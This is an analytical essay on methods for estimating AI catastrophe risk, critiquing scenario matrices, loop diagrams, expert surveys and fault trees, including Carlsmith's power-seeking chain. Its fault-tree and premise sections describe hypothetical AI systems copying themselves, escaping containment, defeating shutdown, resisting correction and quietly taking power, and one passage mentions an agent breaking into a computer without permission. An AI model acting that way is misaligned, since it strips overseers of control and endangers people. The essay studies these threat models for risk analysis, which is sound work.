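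Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

The result can depend on a single judgment. If the experts give frequent incidents a strength of only 1 in pushing the two states towards an agreement, race and agreement tie at zero. The method allows ties, so the dangerous scenario passes too. It also passes if nobody thinks to include the effect of incidents on relations.

The experts might instead add that rare incidents make governments complacent, scoring this effect as +2 for a race and −2 for an agreement. Then no scenario is consistent. If the analyst starts with the race scenario and repeatedly moves every variable to its highest-scoring state, the sequence returns to that scenario after six steps. Incidents bring about an agreement, the agreement leads to better testing, incidents become rare and the race resumes. An analyst who lists only the consistent scenarios would miss this cycle.

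Larger matrices can reveal influences that are hard to see by inspection. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances can each agree, disagree or be indifferent about a public question, and only two of the 243 possible scenarios are consistent. Two of the acquaintances, Tom and Ray, hold the same opinion in both scenarios, although neither directly influences the other. The test can also expose gaps in scenarios written by intuition. In 2012, Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler applied it to the UN climate panel's emissions scenarios and found that the panel had underrepresented futures with carbon-intensive growth.

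The number of scores grows quickly with the number of variables, and fifteen variables with three states each need 1,890. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had one language model play five experts and fill in a matrix of this size for Germany's energy transition. The simulated panel also gave each score a confidence rating. Ross and Ross then varied the scores at random, with larger changes where confidence was low, to see which scenarios remained consistent. This is a good test of uncertain scores, but it can't reveal a variable that all five simulated experts overlooked.

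*Systematically linking qualitative elements of scenarios across levels, scales, and sectors* (Schweizer and Kurniawan, 2016) proposes dividing one large matrix into smaller linked ones for scenarios with several levels. This helps because searching every combination of more than a few dozen variables can be impractical. A group can also leave out any variable that influences none of the others and work out its state afterwards. In a model of catastrophe, the final harm is often such a variable.

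A consistent scenario isn't necessarily a likely one. Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes the method as a way of finding possible stable futures, but a catastrophe can happen without a stable future. In the first matrix, a race with frequent incidents would eventually give way to an agreement, but one of the incidents could kill millions of people before then. The method also adds influences together, so if incidents lead to an agreement only when the public hears about them, for example, each case needs its own matrix. Ross and Ross caution that a scenario can pass the consistency test and still not make a coherent story. Weimer-Jehle acknowledges that the method is a way to study people's mental models of reality rather than reality itself.

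### Causal loop diagrams

A causal loop diagram shows how variables influence one another, with an arrow for each influence. A plus sign on an arrow means that an increase in the first variable makes the second higher than it would otherwise have been, and a minus sign means that it makes the second lower. A closed path of arrows is a feedback loop. A loop with an even number of minus signs (or none) amplifies a change and is called reinforcing, while a loop with an odd number counteracts a change and is called balancing.

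The first matrix contains one reinforcing loop and one balancing loop. In the reinforcing loop, racing increases haste in testing, and one side's haste gives the other a reason to race. In the balancing loop, that haste causes incidents, which reduce the willingness to race. The diagram doesn't show which loop is stronger, so people can agree on every arrow and still expect opposite outcomes.

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) drew a flowchart from cause to harm for each of six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For each, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, then works through an example scenario step by step. In the weapons case, the hazard is an AI model that can help make such a weapon, the event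 is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

Chin classes the weapons pathway as linear, and notes that other risks can involve feedback loops and cascading failures. But people would react to an attack in the weapons case too. A small first attack might lead governments to restrict access to the models, making a second attack less likely, which is a balancing loop. It might also show other groups that such attacks work, encouraging more of them, which is a reinforcing loop. To find such loops, a group could start from Chin's flowchart and ask at each step what people would do next.

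### Group model building and simulation

Group model building means drawing these diagrams with the people who know the problem. Jac Vennix in the Netherlands and David Andersen and George Richardson in the United States developed much of the practice in the 1990s. The method is part of system dynamics, the study of feedback through simulation, which the engineer Jay Forrester founded at MIT in the 1950s.

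In a typical session, participants write down variables privately, then read them out in turn so that quieter people contribute too. The group chooses the most important ones. The facilitator puts the problem in the middle of a large sheet and asks what causes it, what follows from it, and whether any of the consequences affect the causes. Andersen and Richardson wrote "scripts", or timed plans, for short activities like these. They also recommend that one person lead the discussion while another listens for structure and sketches the model, because it is hard to do both well.

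The modeller can then turn the diagram into a simulation. Some variables become stocks, which are quantities that build up over time, and others become flows, which add to a stock or reduce it. Suppose developers release 16 AI systems a month and inspectors can audit 8. The stock of unaudited systems starts at zero, and each month

new stock = old stock + releases − audits

The regulator cuts monthly releases by one for every five unaudited systems. At 40 unaudited systems, releases fall to 8 a month, which is what the inspectors can handle. If the regulator always has the current figure, the stock of unaudited systems rises smoothly towards 40 and never exceeds it. If its figures are six months old, the stock rises to 72 by the eleventh month, then falls to about 16 by the twenty-fifth. The causal loop diagram is a single balancing loop in both cases, so the dangerous first-year peak only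 shows up once someone adds numbers to it.

People don't reliably see this without a simulation. In experiments that Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and John Sterman published in 2009, well-educated adults often misjudged how a stock changes, even with simple graphs of its inflow and outflow.

A simulation can include feedback loops directly, whereas a Bayesian network allows no loops and can represent feedback only by repeating variables for different dates. But a simulation needs an equation for every arrow and a unit for every variable. These are straightforward to specify for audits and hard to specify for trust between governments. Modellers usually check a simulation against past records. No such records exist for an AI catastrophe, although they may exist for parts of the model, such as releases or reported incidents.

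An ordinary run also produces only one path through time and gives no probability. An analyst can get a range of outcomes by drawing many random values for the inputs, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, but somebody has to supply the distributions for those inputs. Stocks and flows describe averages and totals, so they are poorly suited to representing a single theft or disastrous decision.

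### Fuzzy cognitive maps

A fuzzy cognitive map is a compromise between a loop diagram and a full simulation. Bart Kosko, an American engineer, introduced it in 1986, building on maps that the political scientist Robert Axelrod had used to study how leaders reason. The group gives each arrow a weight between −1 and +1, and each concept a level, usually between 0 and 1. The computer then updates all the levels together:

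xᵢ(t + 1) = f( Σⱼ wⱼᵢ xⱼ(t) )

Here xᵢ(t) is the level of concept i at step t, wⱼᵢ is the weight of the arrow from j to i, and f is a function that keeps the levels within bounds. Some versions also add the concept's previous level to the sum. The computer keeps applying the rule until the levels settle or start to cycle.

Take three concepts (racing, haste in testing and incidents) and these weights:

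- racing → haste: 0.8
- haste → incidents: 0.8
- haste → racing: 0.4
- incidents → racing: −0.6

If racing starts at 1 and the others at 0, and f turns every positive sum into 1 and everything else into 0, the map soon alternates forever between two states, one with haste alone and one with racing and incidents but no haste. If f is instead the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the map settles at 0.47 for racing, 0.59 for haste and 0.62 for incidents, whatever the starting levels. The experts' input is the same in both cases, so the analyst's choice of f determines whether the map predicts a cycle or a steady state.

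The numbers are also hard to interpret. An incident level of 0.62 is neither a probability nor a count, and a step has no fixed length, so the map can't represent the regulator's six-month delay. The map is better for exploring which concepts rise or fall when the group changes one of them, ideally under more than one choice of f.

Fuzzy maps are popular partly because an analyst can collect them from people separately and combine them by averaging the weights. But if one expert thinks incidents strongly discourage racing (−0.8) and another thinks they strongly encourage it (+0.8), the average is zero and the arrow disappears from the combined map, as if both thought incidents made no difference.

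### Does building a model together help?

Etiënne Rouwette, Jac Vennix and Theo van Mullekom reviewed 107 cases of group model building in 2002. The reports were mostly favourable, and participants commonly said that they understood the problem better. But many of the reports described a single project with no comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether the model helped or whether participants benefited just from spending two days talking about the problem. These reports were also often written by the people who had run the project, and consultants have little reason to write up a project that failed.

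The evidence has since improved. In a 2016 review, Rodney Scott, Robert Cavana and Donald Cameron found at least 45 quantitative studies of group model building, including controlled experiments, field experiments and surveys before and after the sessions. They found some evidence that it improves communication and consensus more than ordinary facilitated meetings do. They found no comparisons with other methods of structuring a problem, so the research gives little reason to prefer loop diagrams to, say, morphological analysis. They also wanted more objective measures, because many studies relied on participants' answers to questionnaires.

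Agreement on a model is valuable in itself when the group's members have to act together, as in a hospital reorganisation. It is worth much less for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe, since people can agree on a model that leaves out the main danger. Building the model together also makes the experts' later estimates less independent, because they all answer questions about the same variables. An organiser with enough resources could have two groups build their models separately and then ask each group about the variables that only the other included.

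## What did a layered expert model of AI futures find?

Morphological analysis usually produces a list of possible combinations without indicating which are likely or dangerous. Kyle Kilian, Christopher Ventura and Mark Bailey tried to add indications of likelihood and danger to a model of AI futures. They worked at the National Intelligence University, which trains staff for the US intelligence agencies. They released a preprint in November 2022, and the journal *Futures* published the study in August 2023.

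### The model and the ratings

The model has 14 dimensions in three classes:

- Technological transition: how capable AI becomes, how widely it spreads, how fast the change comes, what kind of AI gets there, what speeds it up, and when it happens
- Socio-technical ecology: competition between companies and states, the main type of risk, and the main technical safety problem
- Control: safety techniques, who develops advanced AI first and in which region, international governance, and companies' safety standards

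Each dimension has three or four possible states, which the researchers call conditions. For competition, these are cooperation, isolation, monopolisation by large companies, and an arms race between countries.

The researchers looked for respondents at universities, AI companies and risk organisations, and on online forums. They received 79 completed surveys on how likely the conditions were and 42 on their impact, which many people found hard to judge. Respondents chose from verbal options such as "likely" or "even chance", and the researchers averaged the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. These were the extremes:

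| | Impact | Likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest | Fast takeoff 0.88, arms race 0.86, influence-seeking AI 0.84 | US or Western Europe first 0.78, failures as the main risk 0.74, goal alignment as the main technical problem 0.74 |
| Lowest | Strong company safety standards 0.12, cooperation 0.13 | Low capability 0.27, a region other than the West or Asia-Pacific first 0.27, individual developer first 0.31 |

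In a fast takeoff, an AI of about human ability improves itself into a superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Respondents thought this would have the greatest impact, but they rated its likelihood at only 0.45, below the two moderate kinds of takeoff at 0.55 each. They also found it more plausible that several leading companies would keep pace with one another (0.66) than that a single laboratory or government programme would be the only one with advanced AI (0.38). Kilian and colleagues see this as a move away from the older picture of one system suddenly outstripping everyone. An arms race scored high on both impact and likelihood (0.67 for likelihood).

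Cooperation has a low impact score because respondents thought it would be good, not because they thought it would hardly matter. Kilian's call for participants, *AI Alternative Futures* (2022), explained that the impact scale ran from the greatest benefit to the greatest danger. The call used "greatly increase" and "greatly decrease" to describe changes in risk, but the instructions in the *AI Alternative Futures* worksheet applied the same words to security. Anyone who followed the worksheet literally would have scored the impact questions backwards, although the averages suggest that most people understood what Kilian meant.

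Kilian and colleagues asked experts which of three technical problems would be the most prominent and dangerous. Influence-seeking AI had a likelihood of 0.65, which the researchers take as a sign of growing evidence that AI systems seek power. But someone could choose influence-seeking while thinking that all three problems will probably be solved.

### A missing condition and some extra pairs

Kilian and colleagues report 15,116,544 complete combinations of conditions, which is correct for four dimensions with four conditions each and ten with three (4⁴ × 3¹⁰). They also report 47 conditions in total, but these dimensions contain only (4 × 4) + (10 × 3) = 46. Their results table and the worksheet both list 46.

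This slip doesn't affect the results, but a mismatch in the number of pairs may matter more. The researchers report that 1,120 pairs of conditions remained after they removed redundant and inconsistent ones. But 46 conditions make only 1,035 pairs, and 54 of those combine two conditions from the same dimension. That leaves 981 pairs across dimensions, including any inconsistent ones.

The likely explanation is a set of three "superintelligence scenarios" that the appendix lists after the 14 dimensions. In these, the internet becomes intelligent, connected devices turn into millions of independent agents, or narrow AI systems merge into one superintelligence. The likelihood survey asked about these too. Counting them as a fifteenth dimension gives 49 conditions and 1,119 pairs of conditions from different dimensions, one short of the reported figure. Three entries labelled "ASI", for artificial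 superintelligence, also appear in the study's network analysis, so the researchers seem to have included them.

If this explanation is right, the consistency check removed only pairs from the same dimension. It would have kept low capability together with a fast takeoff, for example. Under the study's definitions, low capability means AI stays about as capable as it was in 2022, while a fast takeoff ends in superintelligence. A group checking pairs in Ritchey's way would surely have ruled this pair out.

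### Averaging likelihoods

The researchers scored each pair by averaging the ratings of its two conditions. For example, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans in every field, had a likelihood of 0.51. A competitive takeoff, in which companies and governments deliberately pursue rapid change, had a likelihood of 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53.

This can't be the probability that both happen, because a joint probability can't exceed the smaller of the two individual probabilities, here 0.51. If the two were independent, the joint probability would be 0.51 × 0.55 = 0.28. The same problem affects every pair with unequal probabilities, since their average is always above the smaller one. The impossible pair of low capability and fast takeoff gets (0.27 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.36.

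Averaging can also make a scenario look more likely as it becomes more specific, even though adding a detail can never make a scenario more probable. AGI alone scores 0.51, but "AGI, and the West develops advanced AI first" scores (0.51 + 0.78) / 2 = 0.645.

The ratings of single conditions aren't probabilities either. The three timelines for advanced AI scored 0.42 for under 20 years, 0.66 for 20 to 40 years and 0.43 for over 40 years, which add up to 1.51. The study's definitions of the first two periods overlap by a few years, but that can't explain so large an excess over 1. The ratings for who will be first to develop advanced AI, a question with four possible answers, add up to 1.99. The scale naturally produces such totals, because someone who finds all three timelines plausible and marks each one "even chance" reaches about 1.5.

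The wording was also unclear. On the form for the likelihood survey, *Instructions*, "very likely" meant 80–95% in the introduction and 91–100% just above the questions. Respondents also had to assume that AI could reach "radically transformative abilities" this century, and then rate the chance that it would remain at its current level. Kilian himself called the survey "rather ambiguous" in a reply to a comment on *AI Alternative Futures*.

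Kilian and colleagues answer that the scores rank conditions along a spectrum and don't predict anything. They stated on the form that the project was not about forecasting or statistics, and in another version of the survey, *Scenario Mapping*, they asked respondents to think of "plausibility" more than probability. This is a fair answer to the complaint about totals, since three timelines can all be plausible. But the researchers are inconsistent, because they also give timelines in percentages and write of the "probability" of influence-seeking. A ranking also doesn't justify taking averages, because it shows only the order of the conditions and not how far apart they are. The averaged scores are probably good enough for sorting conditions into rough groups, such as "unlikely but dangerous", which is mostly what Kilian wanted them for.

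### Four futures

To turn the pairs into scenarios, the researchers used k-means, an algorithm that divides data into groups of similar items. The user decides how many groups there should be, and they chose four. The groups ran from the lowest scores to the highest. The researchers then matched conditions to the groups and wrote a scenario for each one:

- Balancing Act: countries turn inward, AI stays weak, and cyberattacks are the main danger. A few innovators find a new approach, but advanced AI arrives only after about 2062.
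- Accelerating Change: large Western companies gain power at the expense of states, and technology changes faster than institutions can manage. Advanced AI arrives between about 2042 and 2062.
- Shadow Intelligent Networks: general intelligence emerges from many AI systems communicating with one another, over the same period. The main danger is that their goals diverge from what people want.
- Emergence: during an arms race, a secretive programme in Asia achieves a fast takeoff before 2042, and its AI seeks power.

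The algorithm groups conditions with similar scores, whether or not they could plausibly occur together. "Over 40 years" had an impact of 0.34 and a likelihood of 0.43, and "current safety techniques will work on advanced AI" had 0.34 and 0.42. These scores are nearly identical, but they give no reason to think a late arrival would make the techniques more likely to work.

Participants didn't rate complete scenarios either, only their separate conditions. Kilian and colleagues nevertheless write that participants ranked Shadow Intelligent Networks between somewhat and very likely. A scenario made of 14 fairly likely conditions can still be very unlikely. If each condition had a probability of 0.7 and they were independent, the scenario's probability would be 0.7¹⁴, or less than 1%.

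### Correlated ratings and dependent events

Kilian and colleagues also calculated correlations between dimensions and interpreted them as interdependence. The highest was 0.994, between the main type of risk and the main technical safety problem. The correlation was 0.993 between competition and the type of developer, and −0.9 between the factors that speed up AI and international governance. They suggest that such correlations between single conditions mean a change in one could affect another.

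But the researchers had asked respondents to rate each condition independently, not to judge how one would affect another, and meant to evaluate the relationships separately. No respondent gave a conditional probability, such as the chance of weaker safety standards given an arms race. The researchers instead averaged the ratings of all the conditions in each dimension and correlated these averages. They don't state what each data point in these correlations represented.

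If each data point was one respondent, the likelihood averages contain very little information about AI. Only one of the three timelines can come true, so someone with consistent probabilities must give them values that sum to 1 and average one third, whether she expects advanced AI in five years or in fifty. Respondents' averages can differ only because some people give higher numbers than others. A person who often ticks "likely" will have high averages for both timelines and regions. With enough such people in the sample, any two dimensions will be correlated.

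The data points could also have been cells in the matrix of pairs, in which case the averaging rule alone would create correlations. The score for condition A paired with X is (A + X) / 2, and the score for B paired with X is (B + X) / 2. As X varies, both scores change by the same amount, so their correlation is 1 whatever the experts think about A and B. The reported correlations vary too much for this to be the whole calculation, but it could help explain why so many are close to 1.

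Even without these difficulties, a correlation between ratings would not show that the events depend on each other. Suppose three people estimate the chances of a major earthquake in Japan and a major cyberattack in Brazil over the next ten years. An optimist says 20% for each, a moderate 50% and a pessimist 80%. Their ratings are perfectly correlated, even though all three may think the events are unrelated.

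Events can also be dependent when experts' ratings of them are not correlated. In the earlier toy model, a developer with a dangerous capability releases it with probability 0.6 during a race and 0.2 under an agreement. If every expert accepts these numbers and considers a race and an agreement equally likely, they all give a probability of 0.5 for a race and 0.4 for a release. Their ratings can't be correlated because they don't vary, even though a release is three times as likely during a race as under an agreement.

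The network analysis has a similar weakness. The researchers linked highly correlated conditions, and an algorithm divided them into two communities, one leaning towards a fast, centralised takeoff and the other towards slower or more widely distributed change. The conditions listed in the first community have impact scores from 0.53 to 0.88, and those in the second from 0.12 to 0.56. The algorithm may have done little more than separate the conditions respondents thought dangerous from those they thought safe, so the communities may not show which developments go together.

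To model dependence, the modeller has to state how the events are related. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes two common ways to do this. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next step depend on the current state. A copula is a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. The modeller may choose the wrong relation, but other people can see the choice and object to it. Kilian could also have asked experts directly about the relationships, and his call for participants mentions consulting them to build the network.

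### What the model can still offer

The list of conditions is the most useful part of the study. It includes company safety standards and the region where AI develops as well as the speed of takeoff, so a group that uses it as a starting point is less likely to think only about technology. The method also produces combinations of conditions that people might not consider. For example, in Accelerating Change, governance and safety standards improve despite intense geopolitical competition. The scores don't show that this is likely, but a planner could usefully ask what would cause it.

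Kilian also planned to develop indicators for monitoring the conditions, and his call gives a tentative count of 129. Many of the definitions are concrete enough to compare with events since 2022:

- Low capability required AI to progress only marginally beyond the systems of 2022. By 2025, a language model could stand in, imperfectly, for cybersecurity specialists in a risk study. This condition is therefore out, and with it a quarter of the 15 million combinations and the premise of Balancing Act. Respondents had rated it joint least likely.
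- The definition of an arms race includes governments starting to control access to AI, as the US government did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The study places its arms race in Emergence, together with a fast takeoff in Asia, but this part of it appeared in the US without the rest.
- Respondents rated advanced AI in under 20 years slightly less likely than in over 40. Nobody can settle this before 2040, but AI has progressed so quickly since then that the order is hard to defend.

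The boundaries between conditions have also become less clear. The study treats open distribution and development by a few leading companies as alternatives. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) describes both happening at once, with some developers releasing their models openly and others, such as Anthropic, restricting access. He calls openness a spectrum.

That paper cites the earlier study as an example of research on AI as part of a complex system, but Kilian takes a different approach and classifies risks by what comes first. Social conditions can lead to a dangerous use of AI, as when competition pushes a company to release a system before testing it thoroughly. AI can also change society, as when social media algorithms gradually shift people's political views. He puts feedback loops in a separate category because they can make a conflict escalate, and he admits that deciding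 what came first is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem".

Unlike a correlation, this classification shows the direction of each influence. Kilian proposes more scenario mapping and simulation to study how the influences interact. A simulation would also need an estimate of each influence's strength, but the 2022 survey had no question about that.

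## How have chains and trees of events been used to estimate the risk of losing control of AI?

Event chains and trees describe how one event leads to another, which Kilian's survey didn't ask about. The analyst picks a particular disaster or first failure and states which events would have to happen for the failure to lead to the disaster. Researchers have applied this approach mainly to scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves.

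### AND gates, OR gates and branches

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that would produce it. The analyst joins causes with AND gates, which require every cause below them to occur, and OR gates, which require at least one.

Suppose an AI system ends up running outside its developer's control if someone steals it or it copies itself onto other computers, and if nobody then manages to shut it down. Take invented probabilities of 0.1 for theft, 0.2 for copying and 0.5 for a failed shutdown, and assume the events are independent:

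- theft OR copying: 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28
- (theft OR copying) AND failed shutdown: 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14

Adding 0.1 and 0.2 would give 0.3, which counts the cases with both theft and copying twice.

Jackson and colleagues explain that a fault tree also identifies the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of causes that produce the failure. The two in this tree are theft with a failed shutdown and copying with a failed shutdown. Even without probabilities, the tree shows that a perfectly reliable shutdown would block both routes to failure, while perfect security against theft would block only one.

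An event tree works forwards from a first event through branching outcomes, and a chain of events is a single path through the tree. Suppose an AI system has just copied itself. Its developer notices within a day with probability 0.6, and then shuts it down with probability 0.9. If the developer doesn't notice within a day, the probability of a shutdown is only 0.3. The system stays out of control in two of the four branches, so the total probability is (0.6 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.34. Most of that comes from slow detection.

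### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one scenario from the literature. People build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. It produces ever more intelligent successors until one is far more intelligent than humans and powerful enough to take over the world, and that superintelligence then causes a global catastrophe. An AND gate near the top of the tree joins six conditions:

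- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- Somebody builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum did not assign any probabilities, because they considered many of the values too uncertain to estimate without a lot more research. (Baum and colleagues later used numbers to compare two experts' views.)

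The lower layers contain the alternatives. For example, a seed AI could be an emulation of a human brain, which requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the simulation. It could also be a new design, such as an AI that is worse than people at most things but very good at AI research. Most groups of alternatives include a catch-all, such as "other seed AI".

Barrett and Baum name only one specific route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a network of AI systems that becomes intelligent as a whole. Large language models, which have since become the main line of AI research, would probably fall under the catch-all "other AGI". The tree can accommodate them but gives no guidance on estimating their risk.

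Analysts can also easily choose the wrong gate. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the measures to contain a superintelligence fail. They then restate this as requiring an AI that both becomes superintelligent and escapes containment. If the limits and the containment measures fail independently, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, an OR gate gives 0.6 and an AND gate gives 0.1. The AND gate seems right, since an AI that becomes superintelligent but stays contained hasn't taken over.

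Barrett and Baum also added decisions that could change the probabilities, such as setting up review boards for risky research. This part of the model is an influence diagram, which is a Bayesian network with added nodes for choices. Each decision has a separate arrow to each cause it affects, because a review board might easily spot a large brain-emulation project and miss a secret one.

### Carlsmith's six premises

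The best-known chain comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith (2021) wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain by having power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems.

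His argument is that an agent with almost any goal can pursue it better with more power. If its goal conflicts with what people want, it has a reason to resist being corrected. A damaged nuclear plant, by contrast, does not try to stop anyone from cleaning it up. Carlsmith set out six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a rough probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

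| Premise | Probability | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great harm, for example over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.14 |
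| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 0.95 | 0.051 |

Multiplying these conditional probabilities, as in the toy model, gives about 5%. Carlsmith called this estimate "highly-unstable", and his high-end inputs gave about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

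Carlsmith's argument covers some takeovers that Barrett and Baum's tree leaves out, because he doesn't require an AI to improve itself rapidly or a single system to dominate the world. He also thinks humanity's loss of control would almost certainly be catastrophic in itself, whereas Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that it would not be.

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. Their totals ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Giving every premise a probability of 8% would produce a total close to Thorstad's, and giving each 96% would produce one close to Soares's. A few reviewers were reluctant to divide the question this way and did not give every probability.

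AI progress up to 2026 bears most directly on the first two premises. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer, which is evidence about what such systems can do and the demand for them. But setting both premises to 100% would raise Carlsmith's original total only to 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%. Most of the disagreement between 10% and 77% must therefore concern the later premises.

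Evidence on those premises is harder to interpret. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates the claim that some systems will have goals that conflict with human ones from the claim that such systems will seek power. An agent that breaks into a computer it has no permission to use might have conflicting goals, might be seeking power, or might just have misunderstood its instructions. Such a case bears on the third premise and weakly on the fourth, but no incident so far has caused anywhere near a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth premise depends on whether people could stop systems much more capable than today's, and we have very little evidence about that.

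### Mapping the wider debate

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to cover many arguments about AI risk. It built on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the "cruxes" in AI safety debates, the disputed questions whose answers would change people's conclusions. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes how the team extended the diagram using the literature and conversations with experts. Each node is a hypothesis or a crux, and each link shows how one bears on another. The links lead to a set of possible failures, and the software can calculate their probabilities if someone supplies the inputs.

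The team wanted experts to supply those inputs but first had to find out whether the experts understood the terms in the same way. For example, researchers disagree about what counts as a "mesa-optimizer", roughly a trained AI that pursues a goal of its own. If two experts were asked whether mesa-optimizers will emerge, they could be answering different questions. People who weren't already worried about mesa-optimizers might be unable to answer, so most replies would come from people who were.

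The team therefore adapted a method from anthropology called pile sorting. An expert gets cards with terms from AI safety and sorts them into groups that make sense to her. She can add cards, or copy a card that belongs in two groups. An interviewer asks why she put certain terms together and whether her colleagues would agree. Comparing the experts' piles should show where they think about the subject differently.

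When the team described this method, its members had tried it only among themselves and had found no good way to summarise the results except by describing long conversations. Different nodes needed different experts, and the best qualified tended to have the least time. Some disputes were about the links between nodes as well as the probabilities, so averaging everyone's numbers on a single diagram would have hidden disagreements the project was supposed to reveal.

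MTAIR completed a map of the debate and a first software version, which *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* describes as preliminary. The project didn't obtain the broad set of expert probabilities needed to estimate risk from the map.

### Carlsmith's argument as software

In 2023, members of the project published a smaller, quantitative model built in Analytica, a program for drawing influence diagrams and calculating with them. Users set a probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises with a slider, and the model multiplies the probabilities and displays the product after each one. One example in the accompanying article gives a 0.37% chance of catastrophe. Users can also see the chances of catastrophe implied by the reviewers' answers, which have a median of 9.15%, and choose how much weight to give each reviewer.

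The model then combines the estimate from this chain with two broader "outside view" estimates based on comparisons with other cases. The comparison with humans displacing other species might raise the estimate, while the poor record of past predictions of doom might lower it. Users choose the weights. If the chain gives 5% and the comparisons give 1%, an ordinary weighted average is 4% when the chain counts three times as much and 3% when they count equally. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights, which would give the comparisons more weight than the default setting did. Combining the estimates is a sensible way to allow for mistakes in a detailed argument, but the result still depends on the choice of comparisons and weights.

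To show the range of opinion, the model fits a curve to the reviewers' answers on each premise and draws random values from the six curves. About half of the resulting totals are below 1%, and about a tenth are above 15%. The article describes these fractions as the shares of experts who would hold each view, which is misleading because the reviewers' own median was 9.15%.

One likely reason for the gap is that the model draws a probability for each premise separately. Suppose half the reviewers gave 0.9 for all six premises and half gave 0.1. Half the reviewers would then put the total probability at 53%, but six separate draws would all come out at 0.9 only once in 64 attempts. The model mixes one reviewer's worry about alignment with another's confidence that nobody will build such systems, so it produces many sets of opinions that no reviewer holds. Wider uncertainty about each premise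 also lowers the median total while leaving the mean almost unchanged, which matters for Froolow's well-known reanalysis of Carlsmith's numbers.

The workshop participants also doubted some of the premises. They thought $1 trillion of damage was a poor intermediate stage for some takeovers, because an AI might gain resources legally after people gave it more and more authority, or take control quietly through manipulation and economic pressure. They also wondered whether money spent on defence should count towards the $1 trillion.

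If a quiet takeover doesn't satisfy Carlsmith's fourth premise, his chain leaves it out. His first three premises have a joint probability of 0.208, and the fourth is false in 35% of those cases. If one in five of the cases where the fourth is false still ended in a quiet takeover, his 5.1% estimate would rise by 0.208 × 0.35 × 0.2 × 0.95, or about 1.4 percentage points. Carlsmith could answer that a takeover itself does more than a trillion dollars' worth of harm, and that he offered the trillion-dollar figure only as an example. But then the fourth premise would no longer describe a separate stage that people could observe before the fifth.

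Another problem is that the third premise can be true even if some developers build safe APS systems, which might help defend against the dangerous ones. An expert answering the fourth question therefore has to average over worlds with and without such safe systems, and with and without earlier warnings. Several participants wanted to split the third premise into separate questions about how likely developers are to build dangerous systems and how hard it is to build safe ones.

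### Extracting a model from text

Turning a long argument into a Bayesian network by hand can take days. Meyer (2025) tried to automate this with language models in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth. In his system, AMTAIR, a language model first lists the variables in a text and which ones influence which others, and a person can check this list. The program then works out which probabilities the network needs, and the language model supplies them from the text.

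Meyer's chapter *AMTAIR* describes a test of a system on Carlsmith's report. The system produced 23 variables with 29 links between them, and more than 100 questions about probabilities. Carlsmith's main argument contains six probabilities, so the language model must have inferred most of the answers from his prose. In the resulting network, for example, the chance that developers deploy a possibly misaligned system is 90% when incentives are strong and the AI is deceptive, and 30% when incentives are weak and it isn't. Readers could easily mistake these figures for Carlsmith's own estimates.

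The published extract also contains an error. It puts the probability that humanity loses power at 0.208 and the probability of catastrophe, if that happens, at 0.95. Together these imply a catastrophe probability of about 0.20, but the extract gives 0.05. Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises gives 0.208, so the system seems to have attached that figure to the wrong stage. The chapter's textbook example, about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, has the overall probabilities for the sprinkler and the wet grass swapped. A simple consistency check would catch both errors, but not a misread argument that produced consistent numbers.

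Summaries written by people can also contain errors. In *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Meyer attributes six premises to Carlsmith that differ from the originals in both wording and probability. The probabilities Meyer lists multiply to 6.4%, but he gives the overall probability as 5%.

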